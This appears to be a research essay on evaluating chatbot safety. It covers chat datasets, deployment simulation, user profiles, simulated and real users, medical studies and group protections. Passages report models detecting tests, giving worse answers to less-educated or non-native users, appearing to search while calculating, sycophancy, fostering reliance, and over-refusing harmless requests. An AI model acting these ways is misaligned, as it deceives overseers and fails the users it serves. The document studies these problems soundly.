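A percentage threshold also doesn't reflect how many people use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 0.02% of the model's answers would break the company's rules on mental health. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume, that would be about 520,000 such answers a day before other safeguards took effect.

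### Where the prompts come from

Companies rarely share their users' conversations, so outside researchers often build tests from public chat datasets. Two of the best known are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. They warn that most contributors were probably connected with the IT community because the service was hosted on Hugging Face. Members of the Reddit forums where people shared the link may also be overrepresented. Contributors didn't need an account, and this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. Automatic filters flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

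For *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gathered a million conversations from a website where people compare models and follow a public ranking. They describe most of the site's users as hobbyists and researchers who want to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls these conversations evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models.

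| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| English | 53% | 78% |
| Chinese | 13% | 2% |
| Russian | 12% | 3% |
| Spanish | 3% | 2% |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Spanish is rare in both collections, although it is now one of ChatGPT's most common languages. The two differ in topic, though. Most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M were about coding and software, but in a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 62% began with a request for writing help and only 7% with a coding request. Technical people evidently don't always ask technical questions, so the contributors' backgrounds are an imperfect guide to what a collection contains.

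Researchers still rely on both collections. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, list WildBench, WildGuard and WildHallucinations as benchmarks built from WildChat, and use WildChat itself to test 15 models from four companies. Zheng and colleagues used their own collection to build a safety test of 50 attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards and a second test of the 200 most challenging prompts. Selecting for difficulty helps separate strong models from weak ones, but it probably removes many of the plain questions that newcomers ask. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (May 2026) still chose WildChat as the most suitable resource for studying how people talk to chatbots. A newer collection, *ShareChat* (2025), covers several commercial chatbots and 95 languages.

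Researchers get prompts as well as contributors from Reddit. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit posts about quarrels to measure sycophancy. For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), researchers collected 1,452 posts about health and 1,248 about finance, then used language models to turn the requests for advice into standard questions that anyone might ask. The rewritten questions keep the subjects that worry people but remove the details of their lives. Relying on Reddit posts also leaves out people who would tell a chatbot about their debts but would never post about them in public.

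Other tests depend on small groups of paid workers. According to *SimBench* (2025), 173 people in the United States and India rated the 990 conversations in DICES, a dataset about how opinions of safety differ. DICES at least records its raters' age, gender and education, so researchers can see whose opinions they are using. Zheng and colleagues count 338,704 conversations, all in English, from only 143 users in an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

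Expert testers have a different bias, because companies often ask them to think like attackers. They try to extract instructions for a weapon or talk the model out of its rules. This is essential for finding dangerous misuse, but they learn little from it about how the model would respond to the person with the two medicines, who isn't attacking anything.

### When old results can be reweighted

If only the groups' shares of users have changed, a tester can still use an old test by weighting each prompt. The weight is the share of current users in the prompt's group divided by that group's share of the test prompts.

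Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 10 come from a high-risk group that now makes up 15% of users.

| | High-risk group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10 | 990 |
| Share of test | 1% | 99% |
| Share of present users | 15% | 85% |
| Weight per prompt | 15 | 0.86 |

The weighted failure rate now reflects the present mix of users, but it depends heavily on ten prompts. One failure among them adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate, whereas one failure among the others adds less than 0.1. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would give a similarly precise average:

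$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{10 \times 15^2 + 990 \times 0.859^2} \approx 336$$

So the test is now about as informative as one with 336 prompts, and much less informative about the high-risk group. Suppose the model handles all ten of that group's prompts well. If its true failure rate for such prompts were $f$, the chance of ten good answers in a row would be $(1-f)^{10}$, which is 5% when $f$ is about 26%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 26%. At that rate, the group would add almost 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate, even though the test recorded no failures.

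The tester can fix this by collecting more prompts from high-risk users. If they supplied half of the 1,000 prompts, each of their prompts would have a weight of 0.3, each of the others would have a weight of 1.7, and the effective sample size would be about 671. If none of the 500 prompts from high-risk users produced a failure, the tester could be 95% confident that the group's failure rate was below 0.6%.

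If a test contains no prompts from a group of users, reweighting its results cannot show how the assistant performs for that group. The tester can assume that the group resembles one that was tested, but cannot check this assumption using the old results.

Reweighting also requires knowing which group each prompt came from. WildChat records country, language and a scrambled internet address, so a tester could correct for the shortage of Spanish but not for a shortage of older or isolated people. Even telling newcomers from regular users is difficult. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies a larger version of WildChat, treats each scrambled address as one user. It discards 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations to remove likely shared networks, and still advises caution about results for individual users.

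### When people change within a group

In Kitagawa's terms, reweighting corrects for the composition effect but not for the rate effect. It works only if each group's test prompts still represent what that group asks. Suppose isolated users once asked mostly about code and got bad answers 2% of the time, but now talk about their evenings alone and get bad answers 10% of the time. Everyone else gets bad answers 1% of the time. If isolated users are 15% of the total, a correctly weighted test that still uses their old prompts gives an overall rate of 1.15%, but the true rate is 2.35%.

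People often change how they use an assistant as they gain experience with it. Six months after signing up, people in OpenAI's sample of new accounts had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. People may also disclose more as they get used to an assistant, or react differently to its answers. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the general point that once users adapt to a system, its model becomes part of the process that produces the data.

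Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained 81 models and tested them on real prompts from later periods, other user groups and other regions. Performance dropped by an average of 73% even when the prompts shifted only moderately, and drops were particularly common across user groups and regions. But the study measured how well models follow instructions, not safety, and focused mainly on specialised models. A general-purpose assistant would probably lose less performance because it has seen far more varied text.

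*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared 19 open-source models on 12 datasets with timestamped material. It found that results on newer data predicted near-future performance better than results on older data, which were also more likely to be badly wrong.

### Tests drawn from recent conversations

OpenAI now tests new models on conversations that people recently had with older ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next answer, and a language model checks it for about 20 kinds of failure, including encouragement of emotional reliance, invented facts and concealed uncertainty.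 The share of answers with each kind of failure is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers repeat the measurement on its real conversations to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts of failure rates from simulated deployment with the company's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate of a failure changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so if it forecast 10 bad answers in 100,000, the actual number would typically be about 7 to 15.

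For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change for only 11 of 20 failures and was no better overall, partly because many rates had hardly moved. Its worst forecast, of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't reproduce ChatGPT's working environment accurately. Changes in what people asked caused less of the error, but the old and new conversations were only months apart.

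To test a longer gap, the researchers gave 100,000 WildChat conversations to the same models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Early users' conversations are therefore more useful than their age and origin suggest. They can separate common failures from very rare ones, but the average error is too large to detect the 40% changes that OpenAI reports between some releases.

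Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat was much worse at predicting failures that involve using tools or carrying out long tasks, which people rarely asked chatbots to do in 2023. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, because its conversations were with earlier OpenAI models. Because the comparison averages over all users, it can't show whether WildChat predicts failures among older or isolated people.

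Models are also less likely to recognise real conversations as tests. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of the conversations from traditional tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Real conversations may also help expose a model that targets vulnerable users, because they can contain the personal clues that trigger its behaviour.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report gives results on difficult prompts from real conversations alongside forecasts based on a random sample of conversations. The forecasts suggested that, compared with GPT-5.5, answers breaking OpenAI's mental health rules would become about 40% rarer and banned sexual content would become 40% more common. The difficult prompts can't show how often failures occur in normal use, because OpenAI selected them from cases that earlier models handled badly. They also cover only problems that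 some user has already run into. OpenAI created its difficult tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average use.

### What recent conversations leave out

Even a recent sample can leave people out. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which don't stay in a user's history. Someone asking about an abusive partner has good reason to use a temporary chat, so some of the most sensitive conversations may be missing.

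The researchers also sampled messages rather than people, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. People who have left, perhaps because they disliked the flattery, don't appear. Neither do people who haven't joined yet, and nobody can be sure how they will write. OpenAI acknowledges that past conversations may not match future ones after a major product change, a world event or a change of season.

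The simulation also replaces only one answer. Everything before that answer comes from a conversation with the older model, so the test can't show how a user would change over weeks with the new one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their experiment was preliminary and covered failures they already tracked. The published list doesn't name sycophancy, which may depend more on the user's history with the model.

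Tests can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At the volume of July 2025, a failure at that rate could still occur 13,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers suggest deliberately including more high-risk conversations and then correcting for their larger share of the sample, which is the same weighting method in reverse. This works only if they know which conversations are high-risk.

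It is hard to judge whether an answer is safe when the user leaves out relevant facts. If a man asks whether a cold remedy is safe and doesn't mention his blood pressure tablets, the judge sees the same incomplete question as the model and may well approve an answer that is unsafe for him. A larger sample would add more such questions without adding the missing facts. Tests can address this by giving the judge a description of the user.

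Harm that occurs after the conversation also goes unmeasured. The emotional reliance category counts answers that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment, not people who have stopped seeing their friends. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company uses language models to find some unknown problems from users' responses. This can work when someone notices a mistake and complains, but it misses people who believe a wrong answer.

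## Tests that take account of who the user is

Researchers can bring the user's circumstances into a test by writing a profile of the user, having a language model play the user, or recruiting members of the public. Profiles are quick to use, but they include only what the writer thought mattered about a person. Members of the public take longer to recruit, but they do things that nobody thought to write into a profile.

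### Profiles that only the judge sees

*Safe for Whom?* measured how much a safety score changes when the judge is given information about the user. It covered four themes in health and four in personal finance, such as managing debt and buying a home, with six questions on each theme. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any of that information.

People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for each theme. Each client's profile covered 14 facts, such as income and debts. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse, such as a chronic illness, a low income and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept three profiles for each level of vulnerability within each theme.

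OpenAI's o3 model judged each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for the person described in a profile. It rated the likelihood and severity of any harm and the quality of the answer's safeguards, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The scores in the table are approximate.

| User's vulnerability | Generic user | Health advice, judge sees profile | Financial advice, judge sees profile |
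|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The two-point drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models. For example, advice to pay off a credit card with savings may suit a salaried couple but leave a single parent with irregular work unable to pay the rent.

A score for a generic user also stays the same when the mix of users changes. Suppose answers score 5 for a generic user, 5.5 for most real users, and 3 for highly vulnerable ones. If the highly vulnerable share rises from 5% to 15%, the average across real users falls from about 5.4 to 5.1, but the generic score is still 5.

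The models couldn't see the profiles, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored a danger it knew about. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. In one version they started with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in another with those that regular users of AI assistants said they would be most likely to mention. The order made no significant difference, because the two rankings were so similar. On health themes, their top five facts had an average of 4.5 in common.

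With five facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. That was still about one point below the score the same answers got for a generic user. The models may have needed some of the other nine facts, or may have failed to use the five they had. The judge may also mark down almost any answer when told the user is ill, poor and alone. Giving the models the whole profile would help separate these explanations, because missing facts could not cause any gap that remained.

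### Whether the judge is right

No experts checked o3's scores. The researchers revised its instructions until its reasoning looked coherent, but acknowledge that this isn't the same as validating it against human judgments. They take the similar results across models and subjects as preliminary evidence that o3 is a reliable judge, though a biased judge could be just as consistent.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a panel of one author and two clinicians judged 23 of 50 medical answers inappropriate. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each approved between 10 and 16 of those 23. They rejected only 1 to 4 of the 27 answers that the panel accepted, so they erred mostly by being too lenient.

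If o3 scored answers too generously in the same way, the answers in *Safe for Whom?* were worse than their scores suggested for every kind of user. But if it was equally generous when scoring answers for generic and vulnerable users, that wouldn't create a gap between the two groups. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size, which the researchers say depends on the judge, its instructions and the scale.

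Three invented clients can't represent everyone who is poor and in debt, and nobody knows how many real users resemble them, so the scores can't be converted into a rate of harm. Each test also ended after one answer, whereas a real user might have gone on to mention the missing fact.

### Profiles taken from real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same seven-point scale to answers ChatGPT had given real people. The ChatGPT histories from their earlier study in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers in isolation, then scored them again with a profile that another model had compiled from the user's earlier conversations. The researchers called a conversation high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less.

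Gemini rated between 21% and 26% of the conversations in each country high-risk when it saw only the answers. When it also saw the users' profiles, these shares rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and it rated about one in four of the conversations that had seemed safe as unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice went from among the safest kinds to among the riskiest once Gemini knew about the user's health. For example, heavy lifting is fine for most adults but not for someone who has recently had surgery.

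A quarter of the apparently safe conversations is nearly 20% of all conversations, more than the net rise, so the profiles must also have moved some conversations from high-risk to safe. Part of the movement in both directions may be noise, since a language model doesn't always score the same answer the same way.

The profiles describe the person who owns the account, but only 46% to 64% of the conversations concerned the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependant, compared with 1% of men's. A mother's medical history helps little in judging whether a dose is safe for her child. ChatGPT also may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it answered, so the result is best read as an estimate of the risks that an assistant with a full memory could have noticed.

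The high-risk share rose with each generation of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This doesn't establish that the models became less safe, because people may have brought more serious problems to the later ones or had longer conversations with them. Longer conversations are more likely to count as high-risk because the worst answer determines the score. Asking every model the same questions would rule out both explanations.

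To check Gemini's labels, one of the researchers read 100 conversations from each country and found a specific fault in each of the 128 that Gemini had labelled high-risk. The faults included unsafe doses, missing warnings and failure to refer the user to a professional. This check couldn't reveal dangerous answers that Gemini had missed, and a blind review by clinicians would be stronger evidence.

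### Profiles that the assistant sees too

If the assistant is also given the profile, the test measures whether it uses that information. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduces a test of this kind, U-SafeBench. It has 157 profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people but not from the person described. In one example, someone with an eating disorder asks how long a person can go without food.

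The 18 models tested refused only 18.6% of these requests on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8%, while GPT-4o refused 31.9%. Newer models have replaced nearly all of them, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The test counts only refusals as safe, which is a poor standard for ordinary life. An assistant passes if it refuses to order margarita ingredients for anyone with depression, and can fail if it gives a careful answer that explains the risks. The researchers also measured how often models helped when the same requests came from people who wouldn't be harmed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped 69.5% of the time and GPT-4o 80.0%, so some of Claude's extra caution affected people who didn't need it.

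*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on older adults. It lists 50 kinds of risk, drawn from 25 reported incidents, 1,000 posts from a forum about caring for older people, and earlier interviews and workshops. It tests ten models on the same 500 risky requests, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. To count as safe, an answer had to acknowledge the age-related risk and avoid helping with the dangerous part. The table gives results for five of the models.

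| Model | Met both conditions | Failed one | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 43.2% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% |

Several models failed on more than half of the requests, but most of those failures involved only one condition. An answer that suggests waiting for daylight and a helper, but doesn't mention the user's age, is much less worrying than instructions for climbing a ladder in the dark. Most models recognised at least 60% of the requests as unsafe when the researchers asked them directly, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the failures.

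The researchers checked their labels more thoroughly than *Safe for Whom?* did. Two models judged the answers and agreed on 82% of them, and the researchers settled the rest. The final labels closely matched the majority view of online participants (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But GPT-5.1 was one of the judges, so it helped grade its own answers, and it had also selected most of the requests.

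A deeper problem is that the test treats age as a sign of vulnerability. For example, it classes older adults as more susceptible to misleading claims, although older participants in the American experiment on persuasive wrong answers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A 67-year-old retired electrician may need no warning about ceiling lights. The researchers considered all 500 requests unsafe, so a model could score well by warning every older person, whatever they asked.

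Knowing more about a user can make an assistant less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) examines assistants that remember past conversations and argues that harmless personal details can make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, an assistant might answer a question about a poison for someone who has chatted with it for weeks about their garden, but not for a stranger.

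### Whether assistants ask for missing facts

An assistant that has no profile of the user can still ask for the fact it needs. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tests for something close to this. The assistant sees a photograph and a question that look harmless together, and only the judge sees the user's profile. A good answer recognises that something about the user could make the advice unsafe.

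Doctors get much of their information by asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the one finally accepted.

Current models are less thorough. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), models held consultations with simulated patients based on health records. Most of them omitted past medical history more often than any other information, with an omission rate of 93% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for GPT-4o, although the newer model was much better at avoiding repeated questions. A model would be likely to learn about blood pressure tablets from the past medical history.

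### When the answer itself gets worse

User profiles can also reveal when an assistant gives some people less accurate answers to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three leading models of the time on two sets of questions about facts and truthfulness, varying the user's English proficiency, education and country of origin. The models refused more often and gave more inaccurate or untruthful answers when users had weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.

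This would add to the risk of overreliance. The newcomer in the earlier example received 120 wrong answers out of 1,000 and acted on 58 of them. If the assistant made 50% more mistakes for this user, the number of wrong answers acted on would rise to 86, even if the user were just as careful.

Companies have since replaced the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested, so the result doesn't show how large the problem is today. Repeating the test would take little work. The questions have known answers, so nobody has to decide how vulnerable a person is or rely on a model to rate what is safe for them.

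### Simulated users compared with real ones

Unlike a profile, a simulated user can reply to an assistant. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether simulated users are good substitutes for people. GPT-4o acted as an online shop's assistant in customer-service tasks, such as returning an order. A task succeeded if the shop's database ended up in the right state and the assistant had given the customer all the required information.

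The researchers first had GPT-4o play the customer five times in each task. They then chose three tasks for each possible result, from no successes in five attempts to five in five. Simulated users therefore succeeded 50% of the time on average in the chosen tasks. About 40 people from each of nine groups then attempted four tasks each, although the researchers found only 22 people for one group. To compare people with simulated users, they calculated

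$$\text{average gap} = \sum_i w_i \, |h_i - s_i|$$

where $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates of human and simulated users at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level.

| Group | Age | Success rate | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
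| US, Standard American English | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Speakers of Standard American English and simulated users both succeeded about half the time overall, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. At the typical difficulty level, their results differed by 11 to 15 points. American participants as a whole succeeded in 31% of attempts at tasks that simulated users had always failed, and in only 39% of attempts at tasks that simulated users had passed three times in five.

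Some of the gap would have appeared even with perfect simulated users. If they pass a task 20% of the time, they still have a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were easier than they looked. Each group of 40 people also made only about 27 attempts at each level, so chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 5 points. The difference between 13.0 and 14.5 is well within that range, but gaps of around 20 are harder to attribute to chance.

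Age had no consistent effect. Success rose slightly with age among speakers of Standard American English and fell among speakers of African American Vernacular English, although their oldest group had only 22 people. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. But they had recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so they couldn't separate dialect from other differences between these groups. The differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

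Simulated users were also more polite than real ones. They said "please", "thank you" or similar in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62% of the failures with real users to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. The real users misunderstood the instructions or carried out only part of them. A company that tested only with simulated users would see many of the assistant's own mistakes but too few of the misunderstandings that real customers have.

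Results also depend on which model plays the user. With the same assistant and the full set of retail tasks, the success rate was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that switched the model playing the user between tests could mistake a higher success rate for an improvement in its assistant.

### Whether better models make better simulated users

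Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 shop and airline tasks. For each feature of behaviour, such as politeness, they calculated

$$100 \times \frac{2 \min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the figure for people. The result is 100 if the two match. The politeness figures from Seshadri and colleagues, 39.2% and 19.9%, would score about 67.

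The researchers combined scores like these with measures of task success and users' ratings of the conversations. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulators did especially poorly on communication style, where GPT-5.1 scored 47 and people scored 87. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5.1.

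Simulated users tended to give all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change their plan quietly instead of objecting as real people would. Both habits seriously weaken a test for overreliance. For example, a simulated patient who lists every medication in the first message will never get the wrong advice that comes from leaving one out.

In tests for sycophancy and emotional dependence, the instructions given to the simulated user largely determine the result. If a researcher tells a model to play a lonely man who grows fond of the assistant, the model will express fondness. The test can then show whether the assistant encourages him, but not how many lonely men would become attached. But simulated users let researchers test conversations that would be unethical to stage with people at risk, such as one in which a delusion gets steadily worse.

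Both comparisons with real people involved customer service, so the errors could differ in size or even direction in a conversation about a marriage.

### Members of the public asking medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known test with real people. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and divided them into groups that each roughly matched the national population. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider.

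The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined that they had the symptoms, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and used GPT-4o to simulate the participants.

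| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

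The transcripts suggest that more of the models' knowledge was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions than when they described the symptoms. In these conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. People named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 34 points.

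In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and users supplied more later in only 7 of those 16. This casts doubt on the answers people gave in *Safe for Whom?*, where they said they would mention most of the facts that professionals considered relevant. Someone may be willing to disclose a symptom but not realise that it matters.

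People also struggled to recognise the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people ended up listing 1.3, of which 39% were correct. That is only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

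Some people accepted wrong advice, and many failed to use correct advice. A general warning to distrust the chatbot could therefore have helped the person in the dark room but harmed the one who needed an ambulance.

### How well cheaper tests predicted the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether two common tests would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. They compared the models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios with how well people did using the same models. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

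Simulated users did better than real people on average, and they were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did. Real people varied much more within each combination.

The simulated results also barely indicated which scenarios real people would find hard. For choosing a course of action, when simulated users' success rate was 10 points higher in a scenario, real people's was on average only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the model. For naming a relevant condition, there was no relationship between the two rates. These estimates have wide margins of error because there were only ten scenarios for each model.

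The experiment has its own limits. Nobody was ill, so participants didn't feel the fear that comes with real symptoms or know those symptoms first-hand. They worked from a written description that included irrelevant details, and some may have put little effort into a task that paid £2.25. The main results are averages across the whole sample, so they don't show whether older or less educated people did worse. People with poor sight or early dementia may have had little chance of taking part because the study was online.

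The three models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical exams but were unsure whether the people using them would benefit. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and 2026 models.

### Newer medical tests

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which the assistant recommended too little urgency in more than half of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. Someone who asks a chatbot after a relative has said "it's nothing" may therefore get false reassurance from the chatbot as well.

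Such results depend partly on how researchers pose the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on medical scenarios. Switching from an exam-style format to messages like those patients might write changed the models' combined score by 6.4 percentage points. The study involved no real patients, so it can't show what people would have done with the answers.

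A study in Google's health app comes closer to real use. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for an upcoming appointment to one of three versions of an assistant, which differed only in their instructions. Participants had real medical concerns and chose what they wanted help with. The study can show which version works best, but not whether any version is better than preparing without an assistant, because everyone used one. Preparing for an appointment is also safer than deciding whether to seek care, because a doctor will see the patient either way.

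### Choosing a test and paying for it

| | Written profiles | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it can answer | Would this answer be safe for this kind of person? | How does the assistant behave over a whole conversation? | What do people understand and decide after using it? |
| Most serious weakness | An unchecked judge, and facts chosen in advance | Users who are too clear and too cooperative | Rare harms, slow harms and people who don't take part |
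| Main cost | Experts' time to check the judge | A comparison with real people | Recruitment, payment and time |

Testing with real people costs less than companies might suggest. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford study each received £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. That figure excludes platform fees, replacement participants and the time of seven doctors and the research team, but all the data collection took less than two months. A company with a billion users could afford to repeat such a study for every major model.

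Studies need more participants when they compare groups. Suppose 40% of younger people and 30% of older people choose the right course of action with an assistant's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 350 people in each group. That is still practical for studying overreliance, where mistakes are common and appear within minutes.

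Experiments are much less practical for emotional dependence. If a new model doubled the share of users with signs of heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.3%, an experiment would need to follow about 16,000 people in each group for months to detect the change. For such failures, companies have to rely more on records of actual use, along with profiles and simulated users that help them decide what to look for.

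A small study with real people can also make the cheaper tests with simulated users more useful. If a company gives the same tasks to simulated users and to a few hundred people from several groups, it can estimate how far off the simulated results are for each group and correct later tests accordingly. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the assistant or the simulator, or when a new kind of user started using the assistant.

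## Protections for particular groups of users

When tests show that an assistant serves one group badly, a company can retrain the model for everyone or add a protection for that group alone. A group protection requires the company to identify the group's members, by asking users about themselves or inferring membership from what they do. The company then changes, for example, which model answers them, what the model will discuss with them, or whom the company may alert. Finally, it has to check whether people in the group come to less harm.

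Protections for a particular group do less good when the company fails to identify some of the people in it. Suppose stricter rules prevent half of the harm to teenagers who get them, but the company recognises only 60% of teenagers. The rules then prevent 30% of the harm to teenagers overall. A test that applies the rules in every conversation would still show a 50% reduction, because it doesn't include the step of identifying teenagers.

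ChatGPT has most of the common kinds of protection.

| Protection in ChatGPT | Who gets it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Teen version | People who give their age as 13–17, or whom OpenAI's system judges to be under 18 | Stricter rules, and alerts to parents who have linked accounts |
| Distress detection | Anyone whose messages show certain signs | A safer model may answer, and helplines appear |
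| Break reminders | Teenagers, and some adults after long use | A suggestion to stop for a while |
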